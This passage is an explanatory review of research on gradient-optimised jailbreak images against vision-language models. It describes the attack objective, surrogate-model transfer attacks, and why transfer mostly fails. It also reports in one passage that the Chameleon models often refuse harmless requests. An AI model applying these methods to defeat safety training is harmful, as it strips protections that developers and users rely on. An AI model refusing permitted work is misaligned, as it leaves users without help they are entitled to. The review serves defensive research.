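# Why image-based jailbreaks often fail to transfer from one vision-language model to another

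## How vision-language models read images, and what it means for a jailbreak to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped. OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Pro were early commercial VLMs. LLaVA and Qwen-VL are open models, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers set during training. Developers of commercial models add safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

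An attacker can get around that training by computing changes to an image that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The resulting jailbreak image works very reliably on the model it was made for but usually has little effect on a different one. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which place the cause at a particular step between the upload and the answer, so it helps to follow one image through the whole process.

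### From pixels to text

Most open VLMs are adapter-based models, which join a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) describes the common design as a vision encoder, followed by a projector and then a language backbone.

A vision-language model's software first resizes an image to the square size its vision encoder takes, say 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides this square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 in total. For each patch, it computes a feature vector, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents what the patch shows.

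The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on embeddings, which are vectors of a different length that normally represent pieces of text. The projector, which some papers call an adapter or connector, is a small network that bridges the gap. In the Prismatic models it has two layers and converts each patch's vector separately into one of the right length. The software places the 576 converted vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's question, and the language backbone, a pretrained language model, processes the whole sequence and writes an answer. With x for the image and u for the question:

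answer = LM( [ F(V(x)) ; embed(u) ] )

Here V is the encoder, F the projector and LM the backbone, and the semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

A projected vector does not have to match the embedding of any actual word. Karamcheti and colleagues compare this design to prefix tuning, in which engineers steer a language model by putting trained vectors, rather than words, before the prompt. An attacker who controls the image therefore indirectly controls several hundred vectors at the start of the model's input.

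The choice of encoder affects what reaches the language model. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on pictures paired with text, while DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone. Karamcheti and colleagues believe DINOv2 captures low-level spatial properties that the other two miss. They built VLMs that differed only in their encoder and tested them on questions about writing in pictures, like our shop sign. The SigLIP version answered 40.5% correctly, the CLIP version 36.6% and the DINOv2 version 12.6%. Some VLMs combine two encoders by joining their vectors for each patch, which makes each vector longer but keeps the number of patches the same.

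Early-fusion models turn images and text into one shared set of tokens, the units that a language model processes, and use a single network to handle both. Meta's Chameleon is the relevant example for transfer research. Early-fusion models have no separate projector between an already trained encoder and an already trained language model, so explanations of failed transfer that rest on the projector do not directly apply to them. The experiments that vary one component at a time have used adapter-based models. The label "VLM" describes only a model's inputs and outputs, so it does not identify which design a commercial system uses.

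### How builders train the parts to work together

The builder of an adapter-based model starts with a trained encoder, a trained language model and a randomly initialized projector. In the first stage of two-stage training, the builder freezes the encoder and language model and adjusts only the projector until the language model produces the right captions for pictures. The training data for LLaVA v1.5, which Karamcheti and colleagues reused, has 558,000 captioned pictures for this stage. In the second stage, the builder unfreezes the language model and trains it together with the projector on 665,000 more examples, which are mostly questions and instructions about images but include 40,000 text-only conversations with ChatGPT. One-stage training skips the captioning stage and trains the projector and language model together from the start.

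Karamcheti and colleagues found that the captioning stage was unnecessary. One-stage models did slightly better overall on their twelve benchmarks and cost 20 to 25% less to train. The choice between the two procedures makes little difference in ordinary use, but it does matter for whether a jailbreak image transfers.

The encoder stays frozen under both procedures. When Karamcheti and colleagues trained it along with the rest of the model, performance dropped, especially on tasks that require locating an object. Accuracy on one of these, RefCOCO, fell from 64% to 43% at best. Because the encoder is frozen, two VLMs built this way on the same version of CLIP have the same encoder weights, and their projectors receive identical vectors for the same picture, provided it is resized the same way. If a jailbreak image works on one of them and fails on the other, the difference must arise in the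 projector or the language model.

Comparisons like this are possible because Karamcheti and colleagues started from a reproduction of LLaVA v1.5 and, for most experiments, changed only the encoder, the language model, the amount of training, or the data. They also kept the random starting values and the order of the training examples the same. The resulting Prismatic suite contains several dozen open VLMs with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The suite is dated January 2024 on Hugging Face's *PRISM Models* page.

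*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) added 18 new models to the suite by pairing each of six newer language models with three encoder choices. The extended suite supplies much of the controlled evidence on transfer. Its models are small, open and from 2024, so results on them may not hold for current commercial systems.

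### What an attacker optimises

During training, developers adjust a vision-language model so that a desired text becomes more probable for a given picture. An attacker makes a jailbreak image with the same method, but adjusts the picture and leaves the model unchanged.

More exactly, the attacker takes a collection of harmful requests q₁, …, q_N, pairs each with a response y₁, …, y_N in which the model complies, and searches for the image x that maximises

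Σₙ log p( yₙ | qₙ, x )

The objective is the total log probability that the model assigns to the chosen responses, given the requests and the image. Schaeffer and colleagues used this objective, as did much of the earlier work. To attack several models at once, the attacker sums this quantity over all of them.

The search needs the model's gradients because a 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 separate values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. The gradient gives the direction in which to change all of these values at once, by a small amount, to make the chosen responses more probable. Computing it means working backwards from the response through the language backbone, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, using the model's weights at every step. Someone who can only send pictures to a model and read its replies cannot compute the gradient.

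The model on which the attacker optimises the image is the source model. A target model is a different one on which the attacker then tries it. Two properties of a jailbreak image are easy to run together here:

- **Universality** concerns requests. In the strict sense a universal attack succeeds for every possible input. Schaeffer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for an image that draws many different kinds of harmful answer from the model they attacked, including answers to requests that played no part in the optimisation.
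- **Transfer** concerns models. An image transfers if it works on a target model that played no part in its optimisation. When the attacker has optimised against a group of models, success on another member of the group is not transfer.

An image can be universal without transferring at all. It could make one model help with any crime and have no effect on any other model, and researchers keep finding something close to this.

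Schaeffer and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful to the extent that the answer is both harmful and of real use to someone with bad intentions. Other studies use looser criteria, which accounts for some of the disagreement about transfer. Misdescription attacks make a model report the wrong content, for example by describing a dog as a teapot, without asking it to break a safety rule. They are relevant because they also depend on how a second model processes an altered picture, but their transfer does not count as jailbreak transfer.

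### Why anyone expected transfer

The companies that run closed models do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot compute the gradients. They can instead optimise an attack against surrogate models whose weights are available, then use the result on the target model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call this a transfer attack in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The security of a closed model against optimised images depends heavily on whether this works. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every open VLM they attacked, whether or not its language backbone had received safety training. If the resulting images transferred, attackers could use any freely downloadable VLM to develop attacks on closed ones.

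There were good reasons to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models. The older precedent comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel a picture, and found that a change too slight for people to notice was enough. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. A fair share of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data, which suggests that the errors were not just accidents of one training run.

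Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool each of six small classifiers, then tested the pictures on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The 87% came from two simple linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting, and when the same pair swapped roles, the rate was 11.7%. Between two somewhat deeper networks, it was 20.3% in one direction and 6.6% in the other. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors on either of these networks, so the effect was real. But it was partial, weaker than people now tend to remember, and varied a great deal with the pair of models and the direction of transfer.

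Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) later reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that altered inputs largely carry over between models, whether the models were trained with the same technique or with quite different ones, including some that involve no neural network. They then used substitute models to successfully attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to the classifiers' internals. This is the modern form of the transfer attack. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), ranked the cases of transfer from easy to hard: the same architecture trained on different data, different architectures trained for the same task, and networks trained for different tasks. Two VLMs with different encoders and language backbones would seem to belong in the middle of that scale.

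With image classifiers, it is easier to make a second model give *some* wrong answer than to make it give the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a large-scale study by Yanpei Liu and colleagues (2017), which found that attacks with a chosen target label rarely keep that label on a new model. A jailbreak looks more like this harder case, because it has to produce a compliant, usable answer rather than just disturb the model's output.

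On this reading, earlier results on image classifiers never gave attackers much reason to expect jailbreaks to transfer. But when Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers with the same architecture, differing only in their random starting point, attacks aimed at a specific wrong category worked about as well, or only slightly worse, on the classifiers they had not been optimised against.

The precedent from text models is more directly relevant because it concerns jailbreaks. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used open language models to search for suffixes, strings of characters that made the models comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The same suffixes also worked on closed models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Gupta and colleagues report that one suffix, optimised on the open model Vicuna, succeeded around 24% of the time on a group of closed models that included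 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That rate is far from total, but it is a serious problem for a product with millions of users. Not everyone accepts that these suffixes transfer broadly. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose main inspiration was the suffix attack, also cite a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 vision-language models (VLMs) to search for images that, when optimised on a few open VLMs, would also jailbreak others. They mostly failed, though earlier work had made it reasonable to expect success. A VLM combines an image-processing network with a language model, and attackers had already transferred adversarial inputs between models of each kind. Several groups had also shown that altered images could steer a VLM when they had access to its weights.

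## What the transfer tests found

The first attempts to transfer such images between VLMs failed, though they involved only a handful of models. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised images that made a VLM answer any request with one fixed sentence inviting the user to download something from a malicious website. This is not a jailbreak, because the user has not made a harmful request. It is still a convenient test of transfer, since success can be measured by checking for the exact sentence, without anyone having to judge the answer.

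On a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the best images worked every time. But images made on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, an open VLM with a different language backbone. The success rate was also 0% in the other direction.

They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP at once, an idea taken from the suffix attack on language models. An image that has to work on several models may come to rely on weaknesses they share, and a new model may share them too. The image made LLaVA print the sentence 99.8% of the time and InstructBLIP 80.6% of the time. It again scored 0% on BLIP-2, which they had not used in the optimisation.

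Despite that last figure, the optimisation had a small effect on BLIP-2. The model's loss, a measure of how improbable the chosen sentence is for it, fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is the usual average per token, the typical probability BLIP-2 gave each correct token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. This made no practical difference, because a model has to get every token right in a row to print the whole sentence. Bailey and colleagues nevertheless took it as a hint that larger groups of source models might produce transfer.

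Other groups had by then reported altered images that did work on new VLMs. Bailey and colleagues discuss two of these attacks, by Zhao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, and point out that both are misdescription attacks, which change what a model takes the picture to show. A jailbreak image has to act more like an instruction. Bailey and colleagues had informally tried to get this effect by giving an image nearly the same vectors as a written instruction, but could not bring the two close enough for this to work. They concluded that the transferable methods do not simply extend to their own kind of attack.

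Early evidence on jailbreaks proper was mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the images made by Qi, Huang and colleagues made other VLMs' answers more toxic, but were not shown to make those VLMs fully comply with harmful requests. This is partial transfer at best, since producing abusive language is very different from giving usable help with a crime. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) later checked the attacks of both Bailey's and Qi's groups and confirmed that they transfer poorly. The six models in that study included one commercial system, OpenAI's GPT-4V.

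Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed what 18 earlier papers on image attacks against VLMs had found about transfer. Eight had no clear result, four reported transfer, four reported failure and two were mixed. At least three of the four positive reports involve attacks that make a model misread an image. The fourth, by Niu and colleagues, claims that jailbreaks transfer, but it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim.

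### Thirty source models, one at a time

The earlier research, which Schaeffer and colleagues call patchwork, left it unclear whether transfer failed in general or only between the pairs of models that had been tested. Most groups had attacked the same few VLMs, many of them built on older language models without safety training. They had often looked for a narrow kind of bad output, and some never measured how often a model complied without any attack.

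Schaeffer and colleagues' own study, released in July 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, was much larger. They chose 30 source models from their pool of more than 40 open VLMs and attacked each one separately. Most belonged to the extended Prismatic suite, so many pairs of models shared an encoder or a language backbone. The study also included two models from outside the suite, Qwen-VL Chat and DeepSeek-VL.

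They optimised images on three different collections of harmful requests and compliant responses, in case the choice of text decided the outcome:

- AdvBench, which researchers had already used to make transferable text suffixes, has 520 pairs. Its responses are formulaic: each begins with "Sure" and then restates the request.
- The second collection, also of 520 pairs, came from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a language model into harmful answers. The researchers edited these by hand.
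- The third was far larger, with about 60,000 pairs on 51 topics such as fraud, smuggling and stalking. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses.

In every case they kept some of the requests out of the optimisation and used them for testing.

To score the answers, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to describe how harmful and how useful each one was and then rate it from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They had also tried two classifiers built to detect harmful text, but the results often differed from their own judgement. The researchers also tracked the loss on the chosen responses, which can reveal an effect too weak to change what a model writes but misses equally harmful answers that are worded differently.

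Each target model received the requests first with the image before optimisation, then with the finished jailbreak image. If the jailbreak had transferred, the score would have been higher with the second image.

The score always rose on the source models, and the search needed fewer than 500 steps whether or not the language backbone had received safety training. The score did not rise on the other models, and none of the factors the researchers varied made a difference. For instance, an image made on Llama 2 Chat with a CLIP encoder did no better on Llama 2 Chat with SigLIP (the same language backbone) or Llama 3 with CLIP (the same frozen encoder) than on a model that shared neither part. The outcome was also the same for all three collections of text, and whether the search started from random noise or a photograph.

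Schaeffer and colleagues describe these results as "little-to-no transfer" in their summary and as no transfer in the detailed account. The weaker wording is safer because, as they mention elsewhere, success rates on many of these VLMs moved up or down by about 10 percentage points even without an attack. This variation arises because a model samples its words at random. A jailbreak image that raised harmful compliance by two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment does rule out, for these models and this kind of attack, transfer on the scale of the 24% reported for one text suffix.

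### One image for eight models

Bailey and colleagues had suggested using more source models, an approach that had improved transfer for both image classifiers and language models. Schaeffer's team, two of whom had co-written the earlier study, assembled three different groups of eight VLMs and optimised one image for each group.

Each image jailbroke all eight of its source models, including on requests not used in the optimisation. None of the three images jailbroke any model outside its group, even when the search continued for far longer than the source models required.

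Optimising an image for eight models took about as many steps as optimising it for one, and the loss ended up equally low. The image still did not transfer to a ninth model. If an image could jailbreak all eight only through a flaw they shared, the search should have become harder as models were added, and a ninth model should have had a fair chance of sharing the flaw. It looks as if the image instead jailbroke each model in a separate way, which may well be possible because a picture has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values. A transferable image might still exist, but adding more source models of this kind does not seem to help the search find one.

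Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only to near copies of a source model, such as the same VLM after a little more training.

### A model family without the usual projector

All 30 of these source models are adapter-based. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on Meta's Chameleon, then the only open family of early-fusion models. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers trained it from scratch on images and text together, so it lacks the usual kind of projector.

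This design also makes it harder to optimise an image for an attack. To produce tokens, Chameleon in effect rounds the image's vectors to entries in a fixed list. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the tokens, so the attacker can't use the gradient to improve the image. Rando and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation while they optimised the image. They tried a free-form version, which let the image produce any input vector, and a token-based version, which allowed only blends of real tokens' vectors.

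Only the token-based images provide a fair test of transfer. With the approximation in place, free-form and token-based images made for single requests each succeeded about 70% of the time on the source model. Without it, the success rate on the same model fell to 0% for free-form images and 47.5% for token-based ones. A free-form image's failure on a second model is therefore not evidence about transfer, because the image would have failed on the source model too.

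Rando and colleagues made images on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon using 1, 10 or 20 harmful requests. They tried each image with 80 other requests on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon and on LLaVA-1.6, which has a different, adapter-based architecture. They did the same with text suffixes. The table gives the share of the 80 requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
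|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Token-based image, 1 request | 27.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Token-based image, 10 requests | 53.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Token-based image, 20 requests | 51.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text suffix, 1 request | 17.5% | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Text suffix, 10 requests | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Text suffix, 20 requests | 46.3% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The source figures for images come from tests that used the approximation, so they overstate how well the images would work against an unmodified Chameleon-7B.

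No image had any effect on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, the rise from 8.8% to 10.0% amounts to one extra request out of 80.

The 0% score on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon may be due more to that model's tendency to refuse than to a weakness in the image. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack, and the best text suffix got only 6.3% through. Rando and colleagues consider the whole family overly cautious and note that it often refuses harmless requests. So although Chameleon-30B is the closest relative of the source model, its result may be weak evidence about whether the image would transfer to more distant models.

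LLaVA-1.6 is the more informative target because the images failed on it even though the suffixes jailbroke it. This result, from a different team using a different attack, extends the finding of Schaeffer's group to a source model with no ordinary projector. It does not show that transfer would fail between two early-fusion models if the second refused less often.

### The contrast with text

Rando and colleagues also made images and text suffixes on the same source model and tested both with the same requests and judges, so their results are easier to compare than image and text results from separate studies. On LLaVA-1.6, the best suffix reached a success rate of 41.3% and the images 10.0%. Part of this gap may come from the approximation, which suffixes don't need and which weakens an image before it reaches a second model. The approximation is unlikely to account for the whole gap, since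 token-based images made for single requests still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the unmodified source.

Images tend to do better than text suffixes on the model they were made for and worse on other models. When Bailey and colleagues attacked LLaVA directly, an image made it output their fixed sentence every time, while a suffix worked 13.5% of the time. For jailbreaks, the best image succeeded on 92% of requests and the suffix on 82%. An explanation of failed transfer therefore has to account for images' success on the source model as well as their failure on others, which the claim that images are a weak way to attack a VLM does not do.

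The evidence that text-based jailbreaks transfer is less secure than it first appeared. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) argue that adversarial suffixes transfer less widely than earlier claims suggested. But a later analysis, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, describes suffixes as "often transferable" and treats the effect as well established, though surprising and poorly understood. It identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with success on new requests and models. At least one is a property of the harmful request without the suffix, so some requests may be easier than others to get past a new model.

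These positions are closer than they sound, because a suffix can transfer to many models without working on all of them. Results can also vary widely between suffixes. On LLaVA-1.6, the suffix made with 10 requests scored 41.3%, while the one made with 20 scored 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack. An attacker could try a dozen suffixes and keep the one that works. Neither Schaeffer's group nor Rando's found an image that transferred well, except to near copies of the source model. Text and image attacks therefore do seem to differ, with text transferring unreliably and images hardly at all.

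### How far these failures reach

Schaeffer and colleagues say that they made serious efforts to find transferable jailbreak images and largely failed, but they do not claim that none exist. They varied the source models, the text and the starting image, but used the same basic search throughout because they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They acknowledge that a different way of optimising the images might have changed their findings significantly. Their failure is therefore strong evidence only against the kinds of images that their search would have been likely to find.

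The choice of models is the other limit. The Prismatic models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Chameleon-30B is larger but no newer. Schaeffer and colleagues list eleven open VLMs or VLM families, including Prismatic, and none had safety training as a complete VLM, even where the language backbone had received some beforehand. The images failed to transfer even to models without that training, so strong defences cannot be the general reason. But the lack of it also makes these models a poor guide to a commercial product whose developer has trained the complete system to refuse.

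The 2024 check that included GPT-4V is the only direct evidence on commercial models in these studies. Rando and colleagues warn that results may differ for newer models. They expected more developers to move to early fusion, and in 2024 Chameleon was the only early-fusion family whose weights outsiders could use to attack it.

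## The view that each model's projector encodes images in its own way

Rando and colleagues' text suffixes transferred to LLaVA-1.6 but their images did not, although both came from the same source model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this kind of contrast to the way text and images enter a VLM. A written jailbreak reaches every model as the same characters, while an image reaches each model's language backbone through a projector trained only for that model. Vectors that steer one backbone towards compliance may therefore have no particular meaning for another.

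Gupta and colleagues divide attacks into two kinds. A data-space attack changes the input that all the models share, such as the wording of a request or the pixels a classifier receives. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one model. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models' internal vectors are aligned. They argue that an image given to a VLM acts like an attack on its representations, and compare it to a brain implant that stimulates neurons directly.

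### The argument in a simple network

They prove the claim for a very simple network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum of those numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here w is a vector of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a higher output means a more harmful answer.

Now take any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo, and build a second network with

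φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. The second network's output is

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every possible input, even though their internal vectors may look nothing alike.

If an attacker changes the input, both outputs move by the same amount, because both networks compute the same function of that input. Data-space attacks transfer perfectly. Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector δ to the first network's representation. This raises its output by w · δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's representation raises that output by

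w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

So the attack does equal harm to both networks only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. The second network responds as if Q had first transformed the attack, but the attacker worked only on the first network and did not account for Q.

A two-dimensional example shows that an attack on the first network can have no effect on the second. Let w = (1, 0), so that the first network's output is the first entry of its representation, and let the second network's representation be the first's turned 90 degrees clockwise. For an input with φ(x) = (2, 5), the first network outputs 2. The second network represents the same input as (5, −2) and has weights (0, −1), so it also outputs 2. The most efficient attack on the first network pushes its representation in the direction of w. Adding δ = (1, 0) gives (3, 5) and raises the output to 3. Adding δ to the second network's representation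 gives (6, −2), and the output stays at 2.

The share of the attack that carries over is the cosine of the angle of rotation. A rotation of 60 degrees therefore preserves half of the attack, while one of 180 degrees reverses it and makes the second network's answer less harmful than before.

### What happens with 4,096 dimensions

In two dimensions, a random rotation still preserves about 64% of the attack's size on average, though half the time the attack points in the wrong direction. Language models use much longer vectors, with 4,096 numbers each in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

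For the strongest attack of a given size, the share that survives is the transfer ratio

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If Q is a random rotation (the proof also allows reflections), R behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in H dimensions. The squares of all the coordinates must add up to 1, so with thousands of them each is usually tiny. The average absolute value of R is approximately

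√(2 / πH) = √(2 / (π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012

On average, then, about 1.2% of the attack's effect survives, and it is as likely to reduce harm as to increase it. Large exceptions are extremely rare. The proof gives the bound

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

For t = 0.1 this comes to 2 exp(−20.475), or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. The chance that at least a tenth of the attack's strength transfers is therefore below 3 in a billion, even though the two networks behave identically on every input.

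Real models differ by more than a random rotation, but assuming that they differ only by one is a reasonable place to start. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotating the vectors inside a network does not change the range of results that training tends to produce, provided the starting weights favour no direction. Two training runs could therefore easily learn much the same structure in different orientations.

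### Attacks on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues next checked whether larger networks behave like the simple one. They began with the ten ResNet18 image classifiers, between which pixel attacks had transferred well. This time they altered the vectors at one of a classifier's internal layers. At every layer they tried, these attacks worked as well on the source classifier as pixel attacks did, but the same alteration had little effect at the same layer of another classifier.

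The representation-space attack on language models used a soft prompt, a block of trained vectors placed before the request, as in prefix tuning. Users can't type these vectors into a chat window, but a jailbreak image acts through vectors in the same position, so the two attacks are closely comparable.

Gupta and colleagues attacked eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with about 1 to 15 billion parameters. They tested transfer only between models that use vectors of the same length, since a soft prompt of 4,096-number vectors does not fit a model that uses 5,120. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rated how harmful and how useful the answers were. Success on the source model varied greatly with the random starting point of the search, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this instability limits what they can conclude. But even the soft prompts that jailbroke their source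 model failed on the other models.

They then looked for a case in which transfer should succeed. They further trained one Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three separate datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related copies. Soft prompts made on one copy transferred consistently to others, many with the same success rate as on the original copy. This held even between copies trained on different datasets.

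To measure how well two models' vectors line up, Gupta and colleagues gave both models the same 100 passages of text and calculated the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average was above 0.9 for every pair among the 13 copies and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

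Cosine similarity is the right measure for the simple network. If the representations spread evenly in all directions, their average cosine similarity equals the average share of an attack that transfers. A value above 0.9 predicts almost full transfer, and a value below 0.05 predicts almost none.

However, the experiment does not show that alignment caused the transfer. Copies of one model still have very similar weights and behavior after a few hundred steps of further training, so nearly any theory would predict transfer between them. A more demanding test would align one model's vectors with those of another, independently trained model and check whether a soft prompt began to transfer. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, claims that aligning representation spaces restores transfer for both soft prompts and image jailbreaks.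 If those models started out unaligned, this result is much stronger evidence than the comparison of near copies.

### Text jailbreaks on the same VLMs

The hypothesis also implies that text attacks should transfer between the same VLMs where image attacks had failed. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 16 models from the Prismatic suite, all with safety-trained language backbones. They optimised each text suffix on two of the models, then tried it on the other 14 without an image.

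Success rates on the 14 target models ranged from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix. Every suffix worked on at least some targets, so VLMs of this kind are not generally resistant to transferred attacks.

Within that range, suffixes seemed to work better on targets that used the same language backbone as the source models. A shared vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the encoder had nothing to process. The backbone result complicates the explanation, since it suggests that text transfers not only because all models receive the same characters, but also because some models process them in a similar way.

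Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reach a similar conclusion about text alone. They find that jailbreaks in which the model is asked to play a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Both are data-space attacks, so the division between data and representations cannot explain the difference. Angell et al. attribute it to whether a jailbreak relies on representations that models share or on the quirks of one model. On this view, alignment between models' representations matters for every kind of attack, and text attacks tend to benefit from more of it.

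### On either side of the projector

The explanation applies to images only if VLMs diverge at the projector or soon after it. The evidence that they do is indirect but good. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between Prismatic models that shared only an encoder or only a language backbone, and the projector differed in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different VLMs produced for 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Immediately after the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors by the researchers' measures. In the last layer of the language backbone, the vectors were highly similar among VLMs built on the same backbone. The content of the pictures evidently reaches all of these VLMs, but their projectors encode it differently.

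Differences between projectors' outputs are less informative when the VLMs have different backbones, because each projector has to produce vectors that its own backbone can use. If two backbones use unrelated internal codes, even two perfect projectors would produce dissimilar vectors, and the mismatch would lie between the language models. Pairs that share a backbone are more informative because their projectors could in principle produce the same vectors for a given picture, but did not.

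In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues bypassed the projector by optimising a perturbation to an image's already projected vectors, using only the language backbone. The resulting attacks transferred to target models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projector prevents transfer and that the language backbones are similar enough to allow it.

How much this supports depends on which pairs of models they used, and their description of the experiment does not name them. The pairs must at least have vectors of the same length, since otherwise the attack would not fit. Beyond that, there are two possibilities:

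- If source and target had the same language backbone, the attack went from one lightly retrained copy to another. The 13 Llama copies had already shown that vector attacks can survive this. The test would then suggest that the projector blocks transfer between VLMs that share a backbone, and it would leave pairs with different backbones unexplained.
- If the backbones were different, the result conflicts with the soft-prompt experiment. Disturbed image vectors in front of a request are in effect a soft prompt, and soft prompts did not transfer between independent language models.

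The first possibility is more likely because it agrees with the group's other findings. It also makes the test less relevant to real attacks. An attacker can upload a picture but usually cannot insert vectors after the projector, and there may be no picture that produces the disturbed vectors in two VLMs at once.

This attack transferred at the layer where Gupta and colleagues found no two VLMs with similar vectors for ordinary photographs, so similar image vectors are not what made it work. It presumably worked because both backbones responded to the inserted vectors in the same way. The phrase "geometric alignment" can refer to similarity between two projectors' outputs or between two backbones' responses, which are separate properties.

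### Why a high similarity score can accompany failed transfer

Gupta and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) alongside cosine similarity, and the two measures often give conflicting results. CKA compares how the two models relate the inputs to one another, rather than comparing the models' vectors for the same input.

As Kornblith and colleagues define it, the calculation starts with both models' vectors for the same n inputs. For each model it takes the dot product of every pair of vectors, after subtracting the model's average vector. This gives a table with n rows and n columns, in which a high entry means that the model treats two inputs as alike. Calling the two tables K and L,

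CKA = tr(KL) / √( tr(KK) · tr(LL) )

where tr(KL) comes to the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 when the tables are the same up to an overall scale. It can be calculated even for models whose vectors have different lengths.

A rotation leaves every dot product in the table unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property so that CKA could recognise the same learned structure in networks trained from different random starts. It also prevents CKA from detecting the difference that stops an attack in the simple network. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 5) and (5, −2) are at right angles, as is every other pair of matching vectors in the two networks. Their cosine similarity is 0 and the attack does not transfer, but CKA is 1.

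CKA scores do change under other invertible transformations, such as stretching some directions more than others. A low score is therefore a sign of real differences, but a high score doesn't show whether an attack on the vectors would transfer.

The scores are consistent with this view. CKA was always above 0.99 among the 13 Llama copies. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 among independent language models, but soft prompts did not transfer between any of them. Some groups of VLMs also had high CKA immediately after the projector, even though their cosine similarity there was low. Two models could plausibly give the same photographs the same relative positions but orient the whole arrangement differently.

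But the high scores may also be an artefact. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared unrelated tables of random numbers. As they increased the length of the vectors relative to the number of samples, standard CKA rose towards its maximum, while a corrected version stayed near zero. They also compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity, and standard CKA hardly changed when they shuffled which recording went with which picture.

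Gupta and colleagues' comparisons fall into the range where this happens, with 100 inputs and vectors of thousands of numbers. An approximation that Murphy and colleagues give for unrelated random data puts the expected score, for 100 samples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at

4,096 / (4,096 + 101) ≈ 0.98

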